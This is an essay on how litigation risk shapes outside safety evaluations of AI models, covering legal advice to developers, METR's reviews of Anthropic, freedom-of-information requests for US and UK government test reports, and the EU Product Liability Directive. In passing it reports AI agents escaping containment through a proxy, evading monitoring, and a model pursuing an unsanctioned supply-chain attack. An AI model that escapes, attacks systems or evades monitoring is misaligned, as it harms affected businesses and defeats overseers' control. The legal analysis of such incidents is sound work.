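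Published advice is good evidence of what some lawyers want, but developers do not always follow it. Leading developers regularly publish specific and sometimes embarrassing test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's lower score in longer conversations about self-harm.

### The lack of first-hand accounts from AI developers

No outside evaluator or former employee of a leading AI developer appears to have publicly described lawyers blocking an external evaluation for fear of lawsuits. Meta also develops AI models, but Sattizahn and Savage were talking about virtual reality. In the best-known complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI, critics blame competition with Google rather than lawyers.

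This silence is only weak evidence that lawyers don't interfere with evaluators' work. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model. They may also never learn why a developer refused a test. Outsiders learned what Meta's lawyers had told researchers only through whistleblowers and years of litigation. Discovery in the San Francisco suits against OpenAI could eventually reveal something similar, although a California court that followed the Los Angeles ruling would let the company withhold the legal advice itself.

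Without such accounts, outsiders can only guess at the reasons for restrictive contracts, narrow access and redactions. A confidentiality clause may protect trade secrets, and an evaluator may get only a week with a model because the developer is in a hurry to release it. But if a developer insisted that evaluators deliver their recommendations orally, or send their findings only to its outside law firm, fear of litigation would be a much more likely reason than competition.

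### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is a useful case for judging how much a redaction can prove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated, partly from internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

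Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because its rivals would like to know how it is using AI to speed up research. The explanation also fits with Anthropic showing METR the evidence. A lawyer trying to avoid lawsuits would probably have objected to that, because claimants could subpoena METR's copy even if the public never saw it.

METR's October review is harder to interpret. It examined a section of Anthropic's risk report about misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

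METR saw some examples that did not appear in the public version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone harmed by an Anthropic agent that had evaded monitoring would want those examples, since they might show that the company knew its monitoring was unreliable. The examples would probably be less useful to rivals than data on faster research, but Anthropic could have had a security reason to withhold them, because details of gaps in monitoring might help someone exploit them.

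If the aim was to keep the examples from claimants, it was not very successful. METR had said publicly that the examples existed and reflected badly on Anthropic's monitoring, so a claimant's lawyers would know what to request.

### Outside evaluations that developers still allow

Developers have continued to cooperate with outside evaluators as lawsuits have multiplied. METR's reviews of Anthropic appeared more than a year after the Raines sued OpenAI. OpenAI published its own report and an independent one on the Hugging Face attack, although it could expect to be sued over the attack. Many of the breach lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed would have advised a client in that position to write down as little as possible.

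OpenAI's and Anthropic's lawyers therefore either saw benefits in this openness or failed to prevent it. For example, a developer may look worse if it says nothing after a public disaster. But published evaluations cannot show how many other evaluations a developer refused, or how many findings an evaluator softened before publication.

Lawyers may also worry more about studies of the harms alleged in current lawsuits, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, than about the work of METR and Apollo Research. Those two groups mostly study dangerous abilities and loss of control, which until recently had injured few people who could sue. OpenAI researchers helped write the loneliness study that Florida now cites against the company. OpenAI's willingness to join another study of that kind will be a better measure of its lawyers' influence than its willingness to keep working with METR.

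### Casper's argument for written warnings

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the same legal risk could make companies more careful. Companies avoid discussing dangers in writing because an email can later prove what they knew. Casper reasoned that even one written warning could therefore influence a company greatly, since ignoring it would make the company much more likely to lose in court if the danger came true. He urged employees at companies doing risky work to insist on discussing dangers in writing.

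Some readers doubted that an email would add much to testimony. They argued that an engineer willing to write one could instead tell the court that they had warned the chief executive, and that a company that routinely deleted its messages could hardly argue that the missing record proved the engineer wrong. Others replied that managers would claim not to remember the conversation, which is why whistleblowers keep copies. In the Pinto case, Harley Copp's testimony was powerful, but the plaintiffs also had Ford's test reports and meeting papers to support it.

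Readers also pointed out that a mistaken warning can be expensive. A company's lawyers have to answer it in court even if it was idle speculation, and the company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost. One reader, a railway engineer, said train drivers could once choose to sound their horns more quietly than regulations allowed. After somebody mentioned this in an email, new trains got horns that were always loud. The engineer thought the change saved no lives and annoyed everyone living near the tracks, but it spared the lawyers from having to defend the email.

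Casper also suggested that employees would have legal recourse if a company punished them for documenting risks. Readers questioned this, and one found no law protecting employees who simply disobey a company's email policy. Whistleblower laws protect some reports of danger, but an employee would need to check which reports are covered.

The Meta documents raise a further difficulty because, if Williams reads them correctly, the company's lawyers responded to evidence of danger by trying to change the research rather than the product. Casper's argument is strongest when the sender of a warning has kept a copy and may be willing to testify, because the company then cannot alter or lose the warning.

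Casper's argument also applies better to dangers that somebody has already found. In the earlier example, a developer that had found the hazard would repair it, as Casper would predict, but the cost of the repair discouraged the developer from testing. Researchers who test a public chatbot can warn the developer whether or not it wants to hear from them, and so can a business whose computers an escaped agent has entered. But an evaluator who needs access to an unreleased model must first persuade the developer to allow the test.

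## Requests for the records of government AI testers

Anyone can ask for a government body's unpublished test report under freedom-of-information law, whereas a private evaluator's unpublished report usually becomes available only through a lawsuit or a leak. In the United States, the relevant body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

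CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI later renegotiated both and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its tests have produced findings that a claimant might want. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes security problems that CAISI and its British counterpart identified in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

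The public now sees less of this work. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's account, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

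### Commercial information in a test report

Suppose CAISI, rather than a private evaluator, had tested the agent in the cold-storage example and emailed the developer on 2 April. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a journalist could ask NIST for the email and the full report without giving a reason. NIST would have 20 working days to decide, though agencies often take far longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request.

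NIST could withhold only information that falls under one of the Act's nine exemptions, and would have to release the rest of the document if it could reasonably separate out the exempt parts. The developer would probably rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from somebody else.

The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. Since 1974, many courts had treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm and held that information is confidential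 at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is essential.

A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model could easily meet this standard, especially if their agreement has a confidentiality clause. But *Argus Leader* changed less for voluntary testing than for information that companies must hand over. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a campaign group sought safety reports that a nuclear industry body had given the regulator on condition that they stayed private. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. An AI developer could therefore have made the same argument in that court before *Argus Leader*.

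Some of the old requirement has since returned. The newspaper's request predated a 2016 law that bars agencies from withholding most exempt information unless they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a case about a journalist's request for clinical trial records, a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. The drug's maker met that standard because competitors could have used the records. An AI developer could make the same argument about a description of its safeguards. It is less clear that a court would let an agency withhold a finding of 14 escapes in 200 runs because its release could lead to lost customers or lawsuits.

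More basically, Exemption 4 may not protect that figure, because CAISI produced it and the exemption covers only information the government obtained from somebody else. In 2010, the same New York court refused to apply the exemption to the Federal Reserve's records of emergency loans to banks because the Federal Reserve had generated the information itself. NIST might therefore have to release the results after removing the developer's technical details from the report.

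The form of the testing agreement could change this. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can exempt even results it produced itself from disclosure under the Act for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. FedScoop reports that CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, is an agreement of this kind. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding. A requester should ask for the current agreement as well as the report, to check which form it takes.

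### Drafts and classified findings

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a party suing the agency could not normally obtain, including advice and opinions that officials exchange before making a decision. NIST could probably withhold a CAISI scientist's memo about whether to call the agent dangerous, but courts usually require agencies to release any facts they can separate from the advice. In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court also protected drafts that turned out to be the agency's last word, because the agency had never treated them as final. If CAISI never finishes its reports, requesters may get very little.

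CAISI would find it harder to withhold the email of 2 April. Exemption 5 applies to communications within or between agencies, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to extend it to letters from outsiders pursuing their own interests. A developer has an interest in how CAISI describes its model. The email that gave the developer notice is therefore likely to be easier to obtain than the discussion that preceded it.

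Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Judges can review a classification but rarely overrule one. CAISI could plausibly claim this exemption for prompts that got a model to help with a biological weapon, or for details of an unrepaired software flaw. It would have a weaker case for classifying a finding that an AI customer-service agent sometimes ignores its spending limit.

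### How a company can sue to stop a release

Before releasing information that a company has marked as confidential, a federal agency must normally notify the company and consider its objections. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, the company can sue.

*Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) explains how such a suit works. Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing reports on the race and sex of its workforce. The Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act gave Chrysler no right to stop the release, because the Act's exemptions let an agency withhold information but don't require it to. But Chrysler could ask a judge to review the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. It could argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal certain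 business information without legal authority.

Courts generally treat the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least everything that falls under Exemption 4. *Argus Leader* widened the exemption, so it also widened what companies can force an agency to keep secret. Even if CAISI's leaders wanted to publish a developer's confidential data, the developer might be able to stop them.

A company can also join a requester's lawsuit. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, did this after the Department of Agriculture lost at trial and decided not to appeal. An AI developer could likewise continue to oppose disclosure after the government had stopped.

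### The lawsuit over the White House testing framework

The best-documented dispute over government AI testing is about the rules for testing rather than the results. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework but did not publish it.

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a joint effort by government and industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department request went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, rather than to NIST. None of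 the requests asked for a model's test results.

In her sworn statement, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), the Protect Democracy lawyer who sent the requests described the agencies' first responses. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, said it lacked the resources to answer within 20 days. The White House science office would not accept a request as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. The other two agencies had not acknowledged her letters by 1 September.

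Protect Democracy sued that day. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) described the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, without legal authority or oversight by Congress. Two weeks later, the science office produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people involved in the discussions.

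The other refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld records, which came to 60 pages.

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secrecy under another statute) and 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| A draft executive order, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority | 7 | 5 |
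| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

Protect Democracy can challenge several of these claims. According to El-Mallawany, the White House acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. If so, somebody must have classified it later. Agencies may classify a document after receiving a request for it, but they have to follow stricter procedures, and a judge could ask whether they did.

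The claim that the framework is an internal deliberation also looks weak. Exemption 5 generally doesn't protect a policy that an agency has finished and put into effect, and the White House had announced that the framework was final. The claim would be even weaker if officials had sent the text to the companies they hoped would join. Exemption 5 is more likely to cover the draft executive order because the draft came before the decision and involved government lawyers.

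For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about threats to computer systems. The Act could cover a company's report of a vulnerability, but it is harder to see how it covers an entire document the government wrote about how it reviews models.

For the 28 messages, the government argued that it had drawn up the lists of partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. *Argus Leader* helps the government most here, because companies customarily keep such lists private.

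The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Such agreements usually settle which records an agency will search for and when it will answer, but leave it free to claim exemptions. No court ruling on the exemptions had appeared by early November, and the dispute has produced almost nothing a claimant could use against a developer.

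In an earlier request to NIST, made in March 2025, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF, 2025) asked for messages containing words such as "misinformation" between AI Safety Institute staff and members of the institute's industry consortium. There appears to be no public reply from NIST, and no public court ruling on a request for one of CAISI's test reports.

### Requests to the UK's AI Security Institute

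The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, so requests for its records go to the Cabinet Office. Anyone in the world can make a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, including an American claimant's lawyer. The Cabinet Office normally has 20 working days to answer, and can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600.

Five exemptions are especially relevant to a test report. Most are subject to a public-interest test, under which the Cabinet Office must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

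| Section of the Act | What the Cabinet Office could withhold | Does the public-interest test apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Unfinished research intended for publication, if early release would damage it or the people involved | Yes |
| 23 | Information from or about security bodies such as MI5 and GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Other information that it must keep secret to protect national security | Yes |
| 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which they could sue | Not directly, but a court would consider the public interest in deciding whether they could sue |
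| 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to damage someone's commercial interests | Yes |

Under section 43, a developer's objection needs more support than it would under *Argus Leader*. The Cabinet Office would have to show that releasing the report would damage, or would be likely to damage, the developer's business, and then weigh that damage against the benefits of disclosure. Section 41 would not obviously cover the institute's own measurements, because it applies only to information from outside the government. As with Exemption 4, the developer's descriptions of its model would be easier to protect than the number of escapes.

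The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that publishing the institute's evidence would improve transparency and public understanding. A requester could quote that in favour of disclosure. The Cabinet Office could answer that developers cooperate voluntarily and might stop if their results became public. This argument is serious, but weaker for a finding the developer has already described in its own safety documents.

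The factsheet also helps a claimant show notice, because the institute's findings inform its regular contact with AI companies. The claimant could argue that the developer probably received a result, and then demand the correspondence from the developer. The institute also shares its findings with national security partners. If one of those partners is a listed security body, section 23 could exempt material it supplied, and a public-interest argument would not help the requester.

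A requester who is refused records can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. The Commissioner does not appear to have published a decision on the institute's tests. The closest guide is the Commissioner's November 2025 decision about a report on the 2024 general election (ICO, 2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first withheld the report under section 24, then released a redacted version during the investigation. The Commissioner rejected the complaint about the redactions. Complaining can therefore get a requester part of a document, even if the most sensitive passages stay secret.

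A developer has no right to take its objections to the Commissioner or the tribunal. It can tell the Cabinet Office why it objects, and officials should normally consult the developer. To stop the release of the records, it would have to go to court, for example by claiming breach of confidence.

A request is sometimes unnecessary because the tester has already published its findings. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in an incident at the institute. That publication would be good evidence of notice in a lawsuit over a later attack of the same kind.

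### Subpoenas to government agencies

A claimant who is already suing can also subpoena CAISI. The claimant must then show that the records are relevant to the lawsuit, whereas the reasons for a public request do not matter. Anyone can read what the agency releases in response to such a request, but a subpoena may give the claimant documents that the public cannot obtain, under an order that keeps them confidential. For instance, Exemption 4 does not by itself protect commercial information from discovery.

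Federal agencies have unusual power to resist requests for their records. In *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld an FBI agent's refusal to produce records after the Attorney General had forbidden it. Most departments, including Commerce, now require staff to get permission before they testify or hand over documents. A party seeking testimony or documents usually has to explain what it wants, why it matters and why it cannot get the same information elsewhere.

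The claimant's chances then depend partly on the court. A state judge generally cannot force a federal agency to obey a subpoena, because the federal government has not agreed to this. If the Raines wanted CAISI's records for their case in San Francisco, they would have to challenge a refusal in federal court, where the judge would usually ask only whether the agency had acted unreasonably or unlawfully. Claimants in federal lawsuits may do better. The federal appeals courts for California and Washington, D.C., apply the ordinary rules of discovery to agencies' refusals, while the one for Virginia and neighbouring states gives agencies more deference.

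American claimants have even less power to get records from the UK institute. They can ask an English court to collect evidence for them, but English courts refuse broad requests for documents, and the relevant statute does not let the courts order the government to provide evidence. A freedom-of-information request may be the only way to get the institute's own files.

In most cases, the claimant should first request the findings from the developer, which received them and has to comply with discovery. The developer's copy also proves that it received them. Classified findings are an exception, because the developer cannot lawfully hand them over without the government's permission.

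### Official findings and the hearsay rule

In the Suzuki case, a Missouri statute made government reports admissible despite the hearsay rule. Federal courts have a similar exception. In civil cases, they admit a public office's "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation" as proof that the findings are true, unless the opposing party shows that the report is untrustworthy.

In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court decided that such findings can include conclusions. Two pilots had died in a Navy training aircraft, and their families blamed the manufacturer. A Navy investigator had concluded that pilot error was the most probable cause. The Court held that the jury could read this opinion, because it was based on a factual investigation and met the rule's standard of trustworthiness. A court could therefore admit a CAISI report as evidence both that the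 agent escaped 14 times and that it escaped through the proxy.

CAISI's tests are voluntary, so a developer might argue that they are not legally authorised investigations. The claimant has the better argument if the test was part of NIST's ordinary work. The rule does not require an agency to be able to compel cooperation, and Congress has directed NIST to research ways of measuring AI systems. The developer could still argue that a routine measurement under an agreement is not an investigation. That argument would be stronger for a benchmark score than for a study of how an agent escaped.

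Tests under the White House framework may be more open to legal challenge. Allen argues that the framework has no legal basis, and a developer could make the same argument in court. The government has made that argument harder to answer by withholding its record of the framework's legal authority.

Developers can also attack a report's trustworthiness. Judges consider how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing and whether they had a motive to reach a particular result. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a report criticised a company in dispute with the administration, the company's lawyers would ask who had seen the draft. A claimant could ask the same about a report that cleared a company the administration favoured.

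An unfinished report may not qualify as an agency's findings. In *Smith v. Isuzu Motors* (1998), people injured when an Isuzu Trooper rolled over wanted to use memos by staff at the federal road-safety regulator as evidence. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of the memos because they gave the views of individual employees, not the agency's findings. A claimant who obtained a CAISI scientist's draft could still use it to show notice if the developer had received it.

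Congress sometimes bars official findings from damages suits altogether, as it did with the crash investigators' reports on Tesla and the findings of NIST's investigations of building collapses. The NIST ban does not cover AI tests, but Congress could pass a similar one for them if developers said they would not cooperate without it.

State courts have their own rules. California's exception for official records covers acts, conditions and events that a public employee recorded as part of the job, but generally not the employee's conclusions. In a state court in San Francisco, a CAISI record of 14 escapes would be easier to admit than its explanation of them. The claimant could solve that problem with a private report by calling the evaluator to testify, but the Commerce Department could refuse to let CAISI's scientists appear.

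## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation without proving that its developer was careless. The rules come from Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

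Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so the claimant does not have to show what the developer knew. The claimant can still use an outside evaluator's report as proof that the product was unsafe, and to defeat the developer's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### When and where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed the date from 9 December in May. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but an AI service can come under the new rules if an update or the system's own continued learning substantially modifies it, because the law then treats it as a new product. Unless specific safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product in a way the developer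 did not foresee in its first risk assessment and creates, alters or increases a hazard. An evaluator who had tested the model before and after an update could help prove that the risk had grown.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments are late in adopting them. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from an international law firm, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished as well. Its parliament passed a new product liability law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but parliament had received no government bill by 4 December.

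A claimant in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National judges must still interpret their existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

### Who can claim, and against whom

Only human beings can claim for their losses, although an insurer that has paid an injured person may take over that person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally, and damage to property unless the owner used it only for work. A breach of privacy, discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself to support a claim.

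The cold-storage company therefore could not claim under the directive for its spoiled vaccines, nor could Hugging Face for the cost of the intrusion it suffered. Both would have to rely on other national law, which often requires proof of fault. The April email would then matter for much the same reasons as in an American negligence case.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, a term that includes software developers. If one company builds an app on another's AI model and the model makes the app defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, so someone hurt by an American model may have a defendant in the EU. A court would still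 have to decide whether that representative is also liable for a product built on the model.

Chatbot developers may argue that a harmful answer is not a product. The European Parliament and Council said that information is not a product, so these rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper defective. A claimant could reply that a chatbot is software, that running it caused the harm, and that its design produced the answer. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway similarly distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in it.

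The directive probably also does not cover harm from a model that is still in testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory in California and deleted a French family's photographs, the directive would probably not help the family. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that recent incidents with AI agents had intensified the debate over who should be responsible for such harm. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it, and lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

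### Test findings as proof of a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, whether it can learn new behaviour after release, and whether a safety authority has intervened.

*Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the law firm CMS, suggests that an AI tool could be defective because its developer knew from red teaming that it produced harmful output. Knowledge seems to be the wrong test, since a model that gives dangerous answers is just as unsafe if nobody has tested it. The red-team records are more useful as evidence of how often the model fails and which uses and misuses the developer should have expected.

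Several of the directive's principles make an evaluator's findings more useful than they might be in the United States. A developer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, so it cannot excuse a model's escape by saying it was unexpected. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so publishing the evaluator's finding in a safety document would not be a defence by itself. A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This principle developed from a dispute about pacemakers and should suit software well, because every customer may be running an identical copy of a model. If the developer has updated the model since the test, the claimant will have to show that the updated version still had the defect.

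### Disclosure and trade secrets

Many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery, so a claimant may have little power to get documents from an opponent. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over relevant evidence at its disposal, but only what is necessary and proportionate. Defendants can also demand evidence from claimants.

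A company may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A judge can also order it to present complicated material in an easily understandable way. For an AI developer, that could mean turning thousands of raw transcripts into a table of what the agent did in each test.

A judge can order a company to disclose a trade secret, but has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the claimant's need. The judge can also restrict who reads the document, limit who attends the hearing or allow only a redacted copy. A description of how a safeguard works would be a good candidate for redaction. Redacting a failure rate would be harder to justify, although a developer might argue that rivals would exploit the figure.

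The directive's disclosure rules also do not cover disclosure before a lawsuit or by third parties, so national law decides whether a claimant can get evidence from the evaluator. National law also decides how specific a disclosure request must be. A claimant who has never heard of the report may struggle to describe it precisely enough, so it is valuable for developers to name their evaluators publicly.

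Confidential legal advice remains protected, but the scope of protection varies. Reed Smith warns that many member states do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers. An American developer that sends a red-team report through its legal department may therefore get less protection in Europe than in the United States. According to CMS, a Slovenian court would probably ask whether the testing was part of preparing legal advice about the system's potential liabilities, though no court there had yet decided such a case.

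In DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), Germany's chambers of commerce objected that the disclosure rules contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure. They also complained that companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves from speculative requests for evidence. If they are right, the threat of disclosure could lead European companies to write down more, whereas American breach lawyers responded to the Capital One ruling by asking for fewer reports.

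### What happens when evidence is missing

If a defendant fails to disclose evidence that it is required to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This is especially important when the developer's files are in another country. A judge in Germany may be unable to search an office in San Francisco, but can still apply the presumption.

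The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer that never ran a test has no test report to withhold, so the presumption about missing evidence would not apply. Another presumption may help the claimant if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the harm, and the court must presume the defect, the causal link, or both. This is a lower standard than the high degree of probability that many countries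 usually require.

The European Parliament and Council wrote this rule with AI in mind, naming machine learning as an example of complex technology. Claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings to show that they face excessive difficulty. An outside finding about a similar model could provide the evidence that a defect is likely. The rule reduces the advantage of ignorance that Wagner described, though a claimant with no evidence beyond the injury could still lose.

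Countries may apply this rule differently. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding language than "excessive difficulties," and questioned whether the directive allows that.

### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

Under the development risk defence, a developer can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This resembles the rule in the California asbestos case *Anderson* that a manufacturer need not warn of unknowable risks. But the European defence covers unsafe designs as well as missing warnings, and the developer has to prove it.

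Judges refer to the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whether or not anyone at the company had it. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 directive similarly in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), adding that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The court's adviser in that case gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European manufacturer might reasonably be unable to find that work.

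Suppose an evaluator publishes a report on its website in January showing that agents like the developer's can escape through a misconfigured proxy. The developer releases its agent in May without having read the report, and the agent escapes and injures someone. In an American negligence case, the claimant would have to argue that a reasonable developer would have known of the report. In Europe, the developer would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Not having read the report would be no defense, because the report shows that someone had already discovered the defect.

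Accessibility is harder to judge when a report is private. If the evaluator emailed the report to the developer, the developer could hardly call the information inaccessible, even if no one opened the email. If the evaluator sent it only to a rival under a confidentiality agreement, the developer could argue that it had no way to get the report. The claimant could answer that the evaluator used ordinary methods available to any competent tester, but that answer would fail if the discovery depended on a secret new technique.

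Warnings that arrive after release can count too, because the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A developer keeps control while it can still update its model. It also remains liable if the model is defective because it lacks an update needed for safety, so a report in June could affect a claim about a model released in May. But a court can reduce the compensation if a customer carelessly failed to install a repair that the developer supplied.

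The defence may fail if a type of failure is known, even if nobody can predict when it will happen. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applying the 1985 directive considered claims by people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For part of the period, no test could identify which bags of blood carried the virus, but the judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. If other courts agree, a developer that knew agents sometimes break out could not escape liability by proving that it had no means of telling which ones would.

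Member states may limit or abolish the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it except for genetically engineered products.

A published report can also help the developer by starting the time limit for claims. An injured person has three years to sue from the date they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the defendant's identity. A developer could argue that this period began with widespread news coverage of an evaluator's finding. In most cases, the right to compensation also ends ten years after the product reached the market.

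### Testing that the AI Act requires

As CMS explains, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing (red teaming). A lawyer can advise a company not to write down the results of a voluntary test, but this testing and its documentation are compulsory. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having it.

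The AI Act requires technical documentation that describes, where applicable, any internal or external adversarial testing, but it does not oblige every developer to hire outside testers. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their general-purpose models for systemic risks, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They also agree to give the EU's AI Office the outside evaluators' available reports, subject to confidentiality, or to explain why there was no outside evaluation.

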